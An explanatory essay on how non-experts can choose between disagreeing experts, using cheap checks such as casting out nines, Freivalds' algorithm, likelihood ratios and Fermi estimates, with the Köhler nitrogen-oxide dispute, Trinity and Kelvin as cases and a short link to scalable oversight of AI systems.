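# Cheap Estimates and Sanity Checks for Judging Sources Who Know More Than You

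## Choosing between sources who know more than you

People who cannot answer a question themselves usually ask someone who can, and they run into trouble when two such people give answers that cannot both be true. A patient, for example, may get different diagnoses from two doctors. Redoing the doctors' work would take years of training, but the patient may still be able to make a rough estimate, check whether the numbers fit together, or closely read a few claims picked at random. Philosophers have long considered questions about how much people can learn from such quick checks, and when the checks favour one of two rival answers. These questions have lately become practical for people who supervise AI systems.

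On 27 January 2019, viewers of the German talk show *Anne Will* faced a choice between two professors, the lung specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, who disagreed about nitrogen oxides, gases in diesel exhaust. The legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre had led to talk of driving bans in German cities. Late in 2018 the German Society for Pneumology, the lung doctors' association, had cited some 400 scientific papers to argue that the gases harm old and sick people even below that limit. According to DW's *Is nitrogen oxide really that dangerous?*, the society wanted limits lowered further, while Köhler, one of its former presidents, saw no scientific justification for the existing ones. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann describes Köhler that evening as quick-witted, with common sense on his side, and Wichmann as awkward, constantly citing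 numbers and studies. Press accounts the next day described the audience as baffled.

### The novice/2-expert problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman named this predicament the novice/2-expert problem. In *Experts* (Goldman 2001), an earlier paper with the same short title as Grundmann's, he asks whether a layperson can justifiably find one of two disagreeing experts more credible while remaining a layperson. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before the decision is due.

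A general policy of believing what people tell you doesn't help the viewer choose between Köhler and Wichmann. Even if anyone may accept an assertion unless there are reasons against it, as some philosophers hold, that applies equally to both men, and the viewer cannot believe both. To choose, the viewer has to find out something about the two men, what they say, or what others think.

Another epidemiologist watching the programme could have compared what was said with their own views. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account Goldman takes up, says scientists "calibrate" one another this way, or by relying on the opinion of a third scientist whom they have already judged by the same comparison. In both cases they start from their own opinions about the subject. The novice has none, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman likens the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses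 contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good each one's eyesight is. It remains an open question whether a novice can make similar checks on people who know things by study rather than by sight.

The overseer is the less knowledgeable party, who must decide which claim to accept. A source is a more knowledgeable party whose claim the overseer is judging. Either may be a person or an AI system.

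Outsiders can usually judge some parts of an expert's argument. Goldman separates its esoteric statements, which belong to the field and whose truth the novice cannot determine, from its exoteric ones, which lie outside the field and whose truth the novice may be able to determine, at once or later. A statement is *semantically* esoteric if the novice does not understand it, usually because they lack the technical vocabulary. It is *epistemically* esoteric if the novice understands it but still cannot tell whether it is true. For example, any viewer can understand "Nitrogen oxides shorten the lives of some people with asthma", but could not have checked it while watching. A good explanation only helps the novice understand a statement, so a source who patiently defines every term may leave the overseer feeling much better informed without making them any better able to judge whether the source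 is right.

Whether a claim is esoteric or exoteric also depends on the person and the date. Goldman points out that only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. A calculator or a public register can also make an esoteric claim exoteric.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five places where a novice might look for grounds to prefer one expert:

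- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

On the night of the broadcast, Wichmann and Köhler seemed equally qualified. Grundmann notes that a quick search on Wikipedia would have shown that Wichmann was doing research on the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, which Köhler, a hospital director, had never done. Agreement among specialists also leaned toward Wichmann. DW's *German lung doctors admit to mistakes in study* (2019) reports that 112 of the 3,800 lung specialists whom Köhler's group asked to sign its statement did so. But declining to sign is weak evidence of disagreeing, and Goldman warns that head counts mean little when people copy their opinions from one another.

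A source's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but a juror or a television viewer can seldom get them.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) observe in *Non experts* that the list still frames the philosophical debate. They object that philosophers who use it tend to assume novices are competent and unbiased, though real novices often are not.

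### Judging the argument and judging the arguer

A viewer who tries to go by the arguments needs good grounds for the premises and for thinking that they strongly support the conclusion. Together these give the viewer good grounds for the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. It doesn't matter who is speaking, and the same argument on an anonymous sheet of paper would do as well. Novices can rarely do this, because many of the premises are esoteric, and so, usually, is the question of how far they support the conclusion. The opposing expert will dispute that support anyway.

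In indirect argumentative justification, a novice infers from the way two experts argue which of them knows more, and from that whose conclusion is more likely to be true. In Goldman's example, one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of her opponent's evidence, and the opponent never offers one in return. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the best explanation of such a one-sided exchange may be that the first expert has more information or handles it better. Goldman offers this as a fallible indicator.

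He is warier still of speed and smoothness. A quick, fluent answer may come from an expert who has met the objection before and thought it through, or from a skilled debater or well-coached witness. Such style is least trustworthy where people pay for it, as in adversarial courts. The *Anne Will* broadcast supports his caution, since the smoother speaker turned out within three weeks to have published bad arithmetic. Grundmann goes further and doubts that debating performance deserves any substantial weight, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert.

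### Hardwig on blind trust

Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who took a bleaker view of the layperson's position. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts from the case where a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. Hardwig considers the layperson's resulting belief rational, and thinks most of what anyone knows is like this. But the layperson's reasons are about the expert, not the subject, so a layperson may raise objections but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. Between the two, Hardwig writes, "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party". He thinks the right questions would expose only a few of the more obvious quacks, though he allows that signs of bias or bad faith can justify refusing to defer. In a 1991 paper he described such trust as "at least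 partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, dropped the qualifier and called it blind.

The problem is worse when experts disagree. Hardwig allows that if there is some ranking of the experts, the layperson can defer to the best of them. Otherwise, the layperson must suspend belief or, where that is impossible or undesirable, choose on an admittedly nonrational basis. He argues that casual and crude inquiry cannot settle a question that experts have studied at length without resolving.

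Goldman grants that the novice lacks the expert's reasons, which he labels R. But the novice may have other reasons, R*, for thinking that an expert has good reasons, and even for thinking that one expert has better reasons than a rival. This view is closer to Hardwig's than the word "blind" suggests, because Hardwig's formula is also about having R*. They disagree about how a layperson can rank experts. Hardwig thinks she can do so only by asking other experts, whereas Goldman thinks she can sometimes do so by listening to two rivals argue, though he does not claim that this is easy.

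Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's view that belief on someone's word is belief without evidence. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe Boaz Miller's 2015 defence of Hardwig. Miller argues that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that their listeners cannot distinguish these announcements from sound ones. If a listener gains knowledge only when the announcement is sound, the difference must lie in evidence that someone else holds. This argument is strongest when all the listener's evidence is about the speaker, and weaker when the listener can test part of what the speaker said.

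### Where cheap checks fit

Laypeople can assess some objections without the field's own methods, although Hardwig's layperson fails for lack of them. An expert can hardly argue about the physical world without stating totals, units, rates or dates, and a layperson can often check these even when they can't check anything else in the argument.

Köhler's case rested on such a number. *Stellungnahme zur Gesundheitsgefährdung durch umweltbedingte Luftverschmutzung, insbesondere Feinstaub und Stickstoffverbindungen (NOx)*, the statement his 3,800 colleagues had received, compared smokers with clean-living pensioners. A pack-a-day smoker, he wrote, takes in as much fine dust in under two months as a non-smoker breathing air at the legal limit would in eighty years. The difference for nitrogen oxides was similar but somewhat smaller. He argued that if pollution at the limit were as deadly as the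 official estimates imply, most smokers would die within months, which they don't. He called this the strongest argument against the prevailing reading of the studies.

The same paragraph put the dust in cigarette smoke at 100 to 500 grams per cubic metre and the nitrogen oxides at 1 gram at most. The legal limits are close together, at 40 micrograms per cubic metre for the gas and, on Köhler's later figures, about 50 for dust. If smoke holds at least a hundred times less gas than dust, the smoker needs roughly eighty times as long, or longer, to match a lifetime of the gas as to match a lifetime of the dust. Under two months then becomes something like a decade, a mismatch that a reader can notice without knowing any lung physiology.

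According to Medium Magazin (2020), hardly anyone in the German media had questioned the statement until Malte Kreutzfeldt, an editor at the Berlin newspaper *taz*, showed its calculation errors. DW reports that the corrected time for nitrogen oxides was six to 32 years. Köhler admitted mistakes. *Breathe again* (Harris and Fischer, 2019) quotes him telling the newspaper that he did practically everything himself and, as a pensioner, no longer had a secretary. His written correction of 14 February changed the dust figure only to about 2.1 months, but it made the difference for nitrogen oxides 25 times smaller than for dust, which works out to more than four years. He maintained that the "magnitude" of the calculations was right.

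Köhler's argument from smokers failed for nitrogen oxides. Smokers take years to inhale the lifetime dose, so their surviving the first few months is not evidence about the gas. A viewer who learned this gained a little direct justification, or at least lost a bad reason for siding with Köhler. The viewer also gained indirect evidence about how carefully he had worked. But the error did not affect his other complaints, that the epidemiologists mistook correlation for causation and could not separate pollution from the way people live, and those are esoteric. His dust figure held up, but that did not make him right about dust. After a government-ordered review, researchers at the national science academy called in April 2019 for a stronger fight against fine dust, as taz reported.

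Aristotle described this kind of examination in the *Sophistical Refutations*, where he says that everybody, including amateurs, attempts "a rough trial of those who profess to know things". The examiner uses consequences of a subject that a person can know without knowing its theory, but that anyone who knows the theory must know. Wrong answers therefore count against the speaker, though right answers prove little. Aristotle's logic is too strict for a single slip in a calculation, since competent people make slips. The importance of a slip depends on how much of the argument depends on the number.

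### Overseers of AI systems

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do, or could not fully assess, alone. Developers train and correct these systems partly through judgements of their output, which are of little use if the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. A reviewer facing a long proof or a large change to a program is in roughly the same position as the television viewer. The reviewer may also be an AI system that is weaker than the one under review but easier to trust.

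The overseer often has to choose between two answers. In a common method of training language models, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and training then favours answers like it. Users may also get conflicting answers when they ask two systems the same question, or ask one system twice. When both answers come from one model, the credentials and track record behind them are the same, so most of Goldman's list doesn't help, and the overseer has to rely mainly on the arguments. Researchers sometimes create the conflict deliberately. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer, before a weaker judge. In consultancy, the comparison condition for debate, the judge hears one AI system argue for one answer. In sandwiching experiments, non-experts work with an AI that knows more than they do, and researchers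 score the result against experts' answers.

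## What makes a procedure a check

A check is a procedure whose result depends on whether a claim is true, and which takes far less work than establishing the claim from scratch. An overseer who doubts a claim might reread it, ask whether the source is sure, or consider how likely it sounds, but these often give the same result whether or not the claim is true.

### Melchior's sensitivity account

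The philosopher Guido Melchior has worked out the first half of that definition in detail. In *Knowing and Checking* (2019) he sets three conditions for having checked, by some method, that a claim is true:

1. The person used the method in order to find out whether the claim is true.
2. The method was appropriate for that claim.
3. The method correctly indicated that the claim is true.

A method is appropriate for checking a claim mainly if it is *sensitive*, meaning that it would not have indicated the claim was true if the claim had been false. Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition in 1981 as part of a definition of knowledge. Critics objected that people know many things by generalising from past cases, and would often still believe them if the present case were an exception. Melchior thinks sensitivity is necessary for checking, though probably not for knowing.

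In one of Melchior's examples, Mary tosses a coin to find out whether her car's brakes work. Even if the coin gives the right answer, she hasn't checked the brakes. A dashboard light that stays green whether or not the brakes work would be no better. In *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, Melchior (2022) calls methods that always give the same answer monotonous. They are easy to mistake for checks because they give the right answer whenever the claim is true.

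Melchior treats choosing between two claims, p and q, as a separate case. The method must not indicate p when q is true instead. Suppose that either Peter or Frank cleaned the kitchen. Looking at the floor is a good way to check that somebody cleaned it, but the floor would look the same whichever of them did it. The overseer has the same problem, because a test that is good at exposing nonsense may still be useless for choosing between Köhler and Wichmann.

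### Rereading, asking again and finding a claim plausible

Rereading Köhler's statement can confirm what he wrote but not whether it is true, because his comparison with smokers will be there however wrong it is. Comparing his figures for gas and dust in cigarette smoke uses the same paragraph but tests what he says, because the result would have been different if the figures had been consistent.

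Asking the source again is usually monotonous, because a source will answer "Are you sure?" with yes whether they are right, lying or mistaken. Melchior makes the same objection to judging a source's reliability from information that the source supplies. He argues that the overseer needs another source, one that would not go wrong in the same circumstances as the first. Asking a source to show their working is more useful than asking for reassurance, because it gives the overseer something new to test.

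How plausible a claim seems depends a little on whether it is true, because absurd claims tend to sound absurd. But it also depends on what the overseer already believes and how well the source argues. Two experts who appear on television will probably both sound reasonable, and hardly any German journalist found Köhler's comparison implausible enough to work through it.

A sound method can also be wasted if the person using it isn't trying to find out the answer. Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, describes Eliza, who is certain that she bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to calm an anxious friend. Woodard calls this "ersatz" double-checking, unlike that of Gwenyth, who looks up her confirmation because she wants to make sure. An overseer who has already picked a favourite and runs a test for the record is doing what Eliza does.

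In Woodard's example of a good check, Riley solves an algebra problem, gets x = 15, and puts 15 back into the original equation. If the equation was 2x + 7 = 37, this takes one multiplication and one addition, and any wrong value of x would have given something other than 37. Riley doesn't have to repeat the steps that led to the answer, so a mistake in those steps is unlikely to affect the check.

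### Objections to the account

The philosopher Peter Baumann thinks Melchior's account of checking is stricter than the ordinary use of the word. He imagines a chemist who sees a substance catch fire under certain conditions and looks up a published chart, which lists phosphorus as the only substance that does so. The chemist would naturally say "I just checked". Baumann thinks the method would still have pointed to phosphorus if the substance had been something else. In *Replies to the Critics of Knowing and Checking*, Melchior (2023) answers that if phosphorus is the only substance that can ignite that way, the method is sensitive. If the chart reported only what usually happens, he doubts that anyone would still call it checking.

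Danilo Šuster's objection matters more to an overseer. In *A Note on Knowing and Checking* (2022), he suggests that checking comes in degrees. In his example, a doctor concludes from observations and statistics that a patient doesn't have a certain disease. The disease is so rare that she might have concluded the same if the patient had it. Šuster thinks she may still say that she checked, though the family may reply that she didn't check well enough. Melchior answers that she instead checked how likely the disease was. Whoever is right, an overseer often has to settle for knowing how likely something is, so it matters how good a test is as well as whether it counts as a check.

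Arithmetic creates an odder difficulty, because a correct answer could not have been false. With no possible situation in which it is false, the standard logic of "if it had been false" statements counts any method as sensitive. Even a coin toss would be a way of checking that 7 × 8 = 56. Melchior's remedy is to consider impossible situations too, which he admits is controversial. A more practical solution is to ask how often the kinds of wrong answers people actually give would pass the test, which anyone can work out for some tests.

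### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is a test of arithmetic that the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around 950. Suppose a source claims that 347 × 68 = 23,596.

1. Add the digits of each factor, and repeat until one digit is left. For 347, 3 + 4 + 7 = 14, and 1 + 4 = 5. For 68, 6 + 8 = 14, which again gives 5.
2. Multiply the two results and reduce the product in the same way: 5 × 5 = 25, and 2 + 5 = 7.
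3. Reduce the claimed answer: 2 + 3 + 5 + 9 + 6 = 25, which gives 7.
4. Compare. Both are 7, so the claim passes.

If a rival source claims 23,696, its digits add up to 26, which gives 8, and the claim fails.

The test works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. A wrong answer can pass only if it differs from the right one by a multiple of 9. If wrong answers are equally likely to leave any of the nine possible remainders, the test catches 8/9 of them.

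But people's mistakes aren't spread so evenly, so the figure of 8/9 is right only for one particular mixture of errors. Casting out nines catches every answer with a single miscopied digit, unless someone has written a 0 for a 9 or a 9 for a 0. An overseer can therefore use it to choose between 23,596 and 23,696. It never catches swapped digits, because their order doesn't affect their sum, so it can't help the overseer choose between 23,596 and 23,956. It also misses an extra zero at the end.

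### Freivalds' algorithm

In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test for matrix multiplication with a guarantee that holds for every wrong answer. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

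Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose a source claims instead that the product is C, with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). The test, as Karlin, Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, set it out in lecture notes, goes like this:

1. Toss a coin for each column to make a random list r of zeros and ones. Say it comes out as (1, 1).
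2. Multiply B by r. The first row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, so the result is (2, 4).
3. Multiply A by that result, which gives (10, 22).
4. Multiply the claimed product C by r, which gives (10, 23).
5. Compare. The lists differ, so C is wrong.

A correct C always passes. This wrong C also passes if the coins give (1, 0) or (0, 0), because the zero in second place multiplies the column with the error by zero. The other two lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1), make it fail, so the chance of missing the error is 1/2.

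The chance is never higher than that. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and every coin toss except the one for column j is already fixed. In the row with the wrong entry, changing the remaining toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so the difference cannot be zero both times. At least one outcome of that toss therefore exposes the error, whatever the other tosses were.

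Each further round with new tosses at least halves the chance of accepting a wrong product, so after k rounds that chance is at most 1/2^k. For two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A round of Freivalds' test takes about three million, so twenty rounds take 60 million and reduce the chance of error to less than one in a million. This guarantee holds only if the source cannot predict the coin tosses, since a source who knew them could prepare a wrong product that passes.

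Freivalds' test saves little or no work on smaller jobs, such as multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying language-model computations that a customer runs on someone else's computers, explains that the test then takes about as much work as redoing the multiplication.

### How much a result is worth

Most tests outside mathematics sometimes fail true claims and pass false ones. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one claim over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. An overseer updates by multiplying their prior odds of the claim against its rival by this ratio.

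Suppose that 95% of true claims pass a certain check, and so do 20% of false ones. Sources A and B make rival claims, exactly one of which is right, and the overseer checks both. Assume also that the two results are independent given which source is right.

| Result | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Likelihood ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes, B fails | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 76 |
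| Both pass | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 1 |
| Both fail | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 | 1 |
| A fails, B passes | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 1/76 |

If A passes and B fails, an overseer who had thought B ten times as likely as A to be right should now think A 7.6 times as likely as B. If both pass or both fail, the overseer's estimate should not change. The check therefore helps only when one passes and the other fails, which happens 77% of the time in this example.

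An overseer who checks only A's claim, and sees it pass, gets a ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which is evidence for A. If the overseer then checks B's claim and it also passes, the ratio returns to 1. Testing only one source can therefore leave the overseer with confidence that an equally easy second test would have removed.

There is therefore also no point in testing what the rivals agree on. A viewer of *Anne Will* could easily have looked up the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, but both professors were arguing about that same limit. The ratio of 76 holds only if the two results are independent. If the overseer uses a faulty calculator for both claims, the same fault may make both results wrong. In practice, the overseer has to estimate the 95% and the 20% from experience with similar claims.

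### Why failing tells more than passing

Casting out nines and Freivalds' test both check a necessary condition, something that must hold if the claim is true. If the overseer makes no mistake in the test, a claim that fails is false. Some false claims also pass, so passing doesn't prove a claim true. Karlin and colleagues call the equation in Freivalds' test "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for the product to be right.

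Passing a check is stronger evidence when fewer false claims would pass it. If one in nine wrong answers passes casting out nines, a right answer is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. That is useful evidence, but it would not convince anyone with good reason to doubt the answer.

Repeating a test helps only if the new run can catch an error that earlier runs missed. Each round of Freivalds' test can, because it uses new coin tosses. Casting out nines gives the same result every time, so the overseer has to switch to a different test. Casting out elevens, for example, alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right, and compares remainders after division by 11. The factors 347 and 68 give 6 and 2, whose product leaves a remainder of 1. The correct answer, 23,596, also gives 1, but 23,956 gives 9, so this test catches the swap that casting out nines missed. Similarly,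 Woodard describes biologists looking for the same structures in blood platelets with a light microscope and then an electron microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so they are prone to different errors.

A failed check refutes only the claim that the overseer tested. If exactly one of two rival answers is right, refuting one establishes the other, but two sources who disagree about a multiplication may both be wrong. The overseer may also have misjudged what the claim requires, as when someone confuses milligrams with micrograms and rejects a correct dose.

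### Is verifying easier than producing?

Quick checks are possible only where testing an answer takes less work than finding one. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku puzzles, which take much longer to solve than to check. He also mentions websites like Instagram, which take engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether they work. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two secret 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but testing a proposed pair takes a split second.

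Mathematicians can measure how much less work it takes to check a matrix product than to compute it. For n × n matrices, Freivalds' test takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n², which *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) describes as essentially the best possible. Many researchers expected that someone would eventually find a way to multiply matrices almost as fast, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that they were wrong. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the main result, which is that even the best method needs about n^2.25 operations. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying takes ten times as much work as checking when n is 10,000, and the gap keeps growing with n.

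The proof is itself easier to check than to find. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding that version and running it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it. Someone still has to read the formal statement to see what the computer has checked. Maier read it and found it short and readable, though it leaves out division, which the theorem in the written paper allows.

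The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general rule that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. He thinks people get the idea from a biased sample. The famous examples come from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are, roughly speaking, easy to verify. Outside NP, verifying can be harder. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

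One reply is that a customer who wants a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop, and ask the programmer to try again. This works when many solutions are acceptable, but often there is only one right answer. For example, a patient with two conflicting diagnoses can't rule one out just because it is harder to confirm.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, to this question. He reasons that if people can generally verify solutions easily, they can safely delegate work they don't understand. As evidence that people often can't verify solutions easily, he points to the ordinary goods around his house, where a close look would usually turn up faults that the buyer had missed. A buyer can tell at once that a chair holds their weight, but not what it will do to their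 back over several years. Similarly, any visitor to Wei's website can see that the pages load, but very few could tell whether the site is leaking passwords.

The two sides often discuss different properties of the same object. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that it is much easier to confirm a bug that a language model has pointed out than to find it yourself. That is a good reason to expect that people can recognise bad code with help, but not that they can recognise good code, because someone who has confirmed three bugs still doesn't know whether there is a fourth.

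An overseer may be able to choose between two rivals without certifying either. If two sales-tax programs disagree about a receipt, a shopkeeper who cannot read code can work out the tax by hand and reject at least one of them. If the programs agree on every receipt the shopkeeper tries, one may still be sending customers' card numbers to a thief, and checking more receipts will not show which.

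## How a Fermi estimate works and how accurate it is

The shopkeeper could work out the tax exactly. An overseer can't do that for most numbers that sources state, such as how many people have a disease or what a project will cost, but can often work out a rough value. To make a Fermi estimate, a person splits an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiplies the guesses.

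The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. On 16 July 1945 he stood about ten miles from Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico. He dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet as the blast wave passed, and it carried them about two and a half metres. From this he estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT, or 10 kilotons. The official figure was later 21 kilotons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) revised it to 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, based on traces in the glass that the explosion made from sand. Fermi's estimate was too low by a factor of two or two and a half, well within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

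Fermi left no account of how he converted the paper's movement into kilotons. Katz (2021) suggests a method in *Fermi at Trinity*. A shift of 2.5 metres implies that the blast wave still carried about 1.5 kilotons of energy when it reached Fermi. According to wartime theory, that was about 15% of the total, which gives 10 kilotons. Katz calls the result a lower bound, because the bomb also gave off energy as radiation.

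Both inputs could easily have been wrong. An official history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, gives the shift as two and a half feet. In Katz's formulas the energy depends on the square of the shift, so that error would have cut the estimate to less than 1 kiloton. An early computer calculation put the blast wave's share at 1.6%, not 15%, which would have led Fermi to estimate about 90 kilotons.

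It also matters which quantity a figure refers to. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) got 9.1 kilotons from four pieces of the same kind of glass, which is very close to Fermi's answer. But their figure covers only fission in the bomb's plutonium core, and they still give 21 kilotons for the whole explosion.

### A worked example

*Introduction to Fermi estimates*, a set of notes from a 2022 summer-camp class, estimates how many people watched Tucker Carlson's programme on the American channel Fox News on a typical day that year. It splits the question into four factors. The teacher gave a range for each one except the population, which he treated as known.

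| Factor | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Share who regularly watch the news | 5% | 30% | 12.2% |
| Share of those who watch Fox | 30% | 50% | 38.7% |
| Share of those who watch Carlson | 50% | 90% | 67.1% |

Each middle value is the square root of the low estimate times the high estimate, so it is above the low by the same factor as it is below the high. Multiplying the middle values gives about 9.5 million viewers.

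Multiplying all the low values gives 2.25 million, and all the high ones 40.5 million. That range is wider than it needs to be if the errors are unrelated, because it is unlikely that every guess is at its worst in the same direction. Logarithms give a fairer range:

1. Divide each high value by its middle value. This gives 2.45 for news, 1.29 for Fox and 1.34 for Carlson.
2. Take the base-10 logarithms, which are 0.389, 0.111 and 0.128.
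3. Square these and add them: 0.151 + 0.012 + 0.016 = 0.18, to two places.
4. Take the square root, about 0.424.
5. Turn that back into an ordinary number. Ten to the power 0.424 is about 2.66.

The estimate is therefore 9.5 million, give or take a factor of 2.66, which gives a range of roughly 3.6 to 25 million. The teacher got the same range and was 90% confident in it. The true figure was about 3 million, just below that range.

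He thought he had misjudged the share of people who regularly watch the news. If his other middle values were right, that share was below 4%, but his range started at 5%. It also accounts for most of the sum in step 3. Knowing the other two shares exactly would have narrowed the uncertainty only from a factor of 2.66 to 2.45, so the best way to spend ten minutes improving the estimate would have been to look up news audiences.

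The notes give both a range and an answer for six questions, and four of the ranges contained the answer. In the worst miss, the teacher estimated that the Chinese Communist Party had 5 to 30 million members, but it has nearly 100 million.

### Why errors partly cancel

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the errors in a Fermi estimate's factors add on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some factors will be estimated too high and others too low, and the spread of the total error grows with the square root of the number of factors.

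Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning the guesser is, say, 90% sure that the true value is between a third of the guess and three times the guess. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477. If the errors are independent, the spread of the total on the log scale is √5 × 0.477, or 1.07, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, about 12. If all five errors are in the same direction, the logarithms add up, and the answer can be wrong by a factor of 3^5, or 243.

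Real estimates usually fall somewhere between. Someone who overrates how many people watch the news may well overrate how many watch Fox, because both guesses come from the same picture of American evenings. A modest correlation does a lot of damage when there are many factors:

| Factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 between every pair | All errors push the same way |
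|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 32 | 525 | 59,049 |

The arithmetic also assumes that the true values of the factors would multiply to the true answer. The ranges around the factors don't account for anything the guesser left out. When the teacher asked his class what the camp cost to run, students guessed about $50,000 to $150,000, and some had forgotten the staff, the food or the common rooms. His own best estimate was around $170,000.

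### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a much more famous mistake of this kind. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, which he presented in 1862, he treated the Earth as a solid ball that began at one high temperature and has been losing heat by conduction ever since. The rock gets hotter with depth, by about 1°F for every 50 feet. In Kelvin's model this gradient is steep at first and flattens as the outer rock cools, so it shows how long the cooling has lasted:

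age = T² / (π × κ × G²)

Kelvin used 7,000°F for the starting temperature T, 0.02°F per foot for the temperature gradient near the surface G, and 400 square feet a year for κ, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. These values give 49,000,000 / (π × 400 × 0.0004), or about 98 million years. He gave a range of 20 to 400 million years because he was unsure of the melting point and conductivity of rock. By 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million.

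The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin was using physics to check the claims of geologists, many of whom had assumed almost unlimited time. Geologists such as Archibald Geikie, who reasoned from how slowly rivers wear down land and lay down sediment, insisted on about 100 million years. Their estimate was also far too low, but it was closer than Kelvin's, and most of them could not challenge his mathematics.

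The engineer John Perry, who had once been Kelvin's assistant, considered it hopeless to look for a slip in Kelvin's arithmetic and examined the assumptions instead. In Kelvin's model, 100 million years of cooling draws heat from little more than the outermost hundred kilometres or so of rock. Perry pointed out in *Nature* in 1895 that the interior might carry heat much better than the crust, for example if it is partly fluid and can move. Heat from deep down would then keep the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer, and the Earth could be two or three billion years old.

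Rock in the Earth's mantle is solid but circulates very slowly. Allowing for this circulation changes Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age much more than adding heat from radioactivity does, although popular accounts often blame his error on radioactivity, which nobody had discovered when he made his first estimate. His range of 20 to 400 million years allowed for large errors in the numbers he put into the formula, but not for the formula itself being wrong. An overseer who checked each number separately would not have noticed that the formula was wrong.

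### Do people estimate better in parts?

Splitting a quantity into parts doesn't always help, even when the parts are the right ones. Five guesses that are each good to within a factor of 3 give an answer that is good to within a factor of 12, so someone who can guess the whole to within a factor of 5 will do better to guess it directly.

*Introduction to Fermi estimates* sketches a proof that splitting a quantity into parts is better than guessing it whole. The proof assumes that the spread of people's guesses, measured in logarithms, is proportional to the average logarithm. But that average depends on the unit. Switching from metres to centimetres adds 2 to every base-10 logarithm without changing the spread, so the proof would lead to different advice for the same guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether people guess parts better than wholes.

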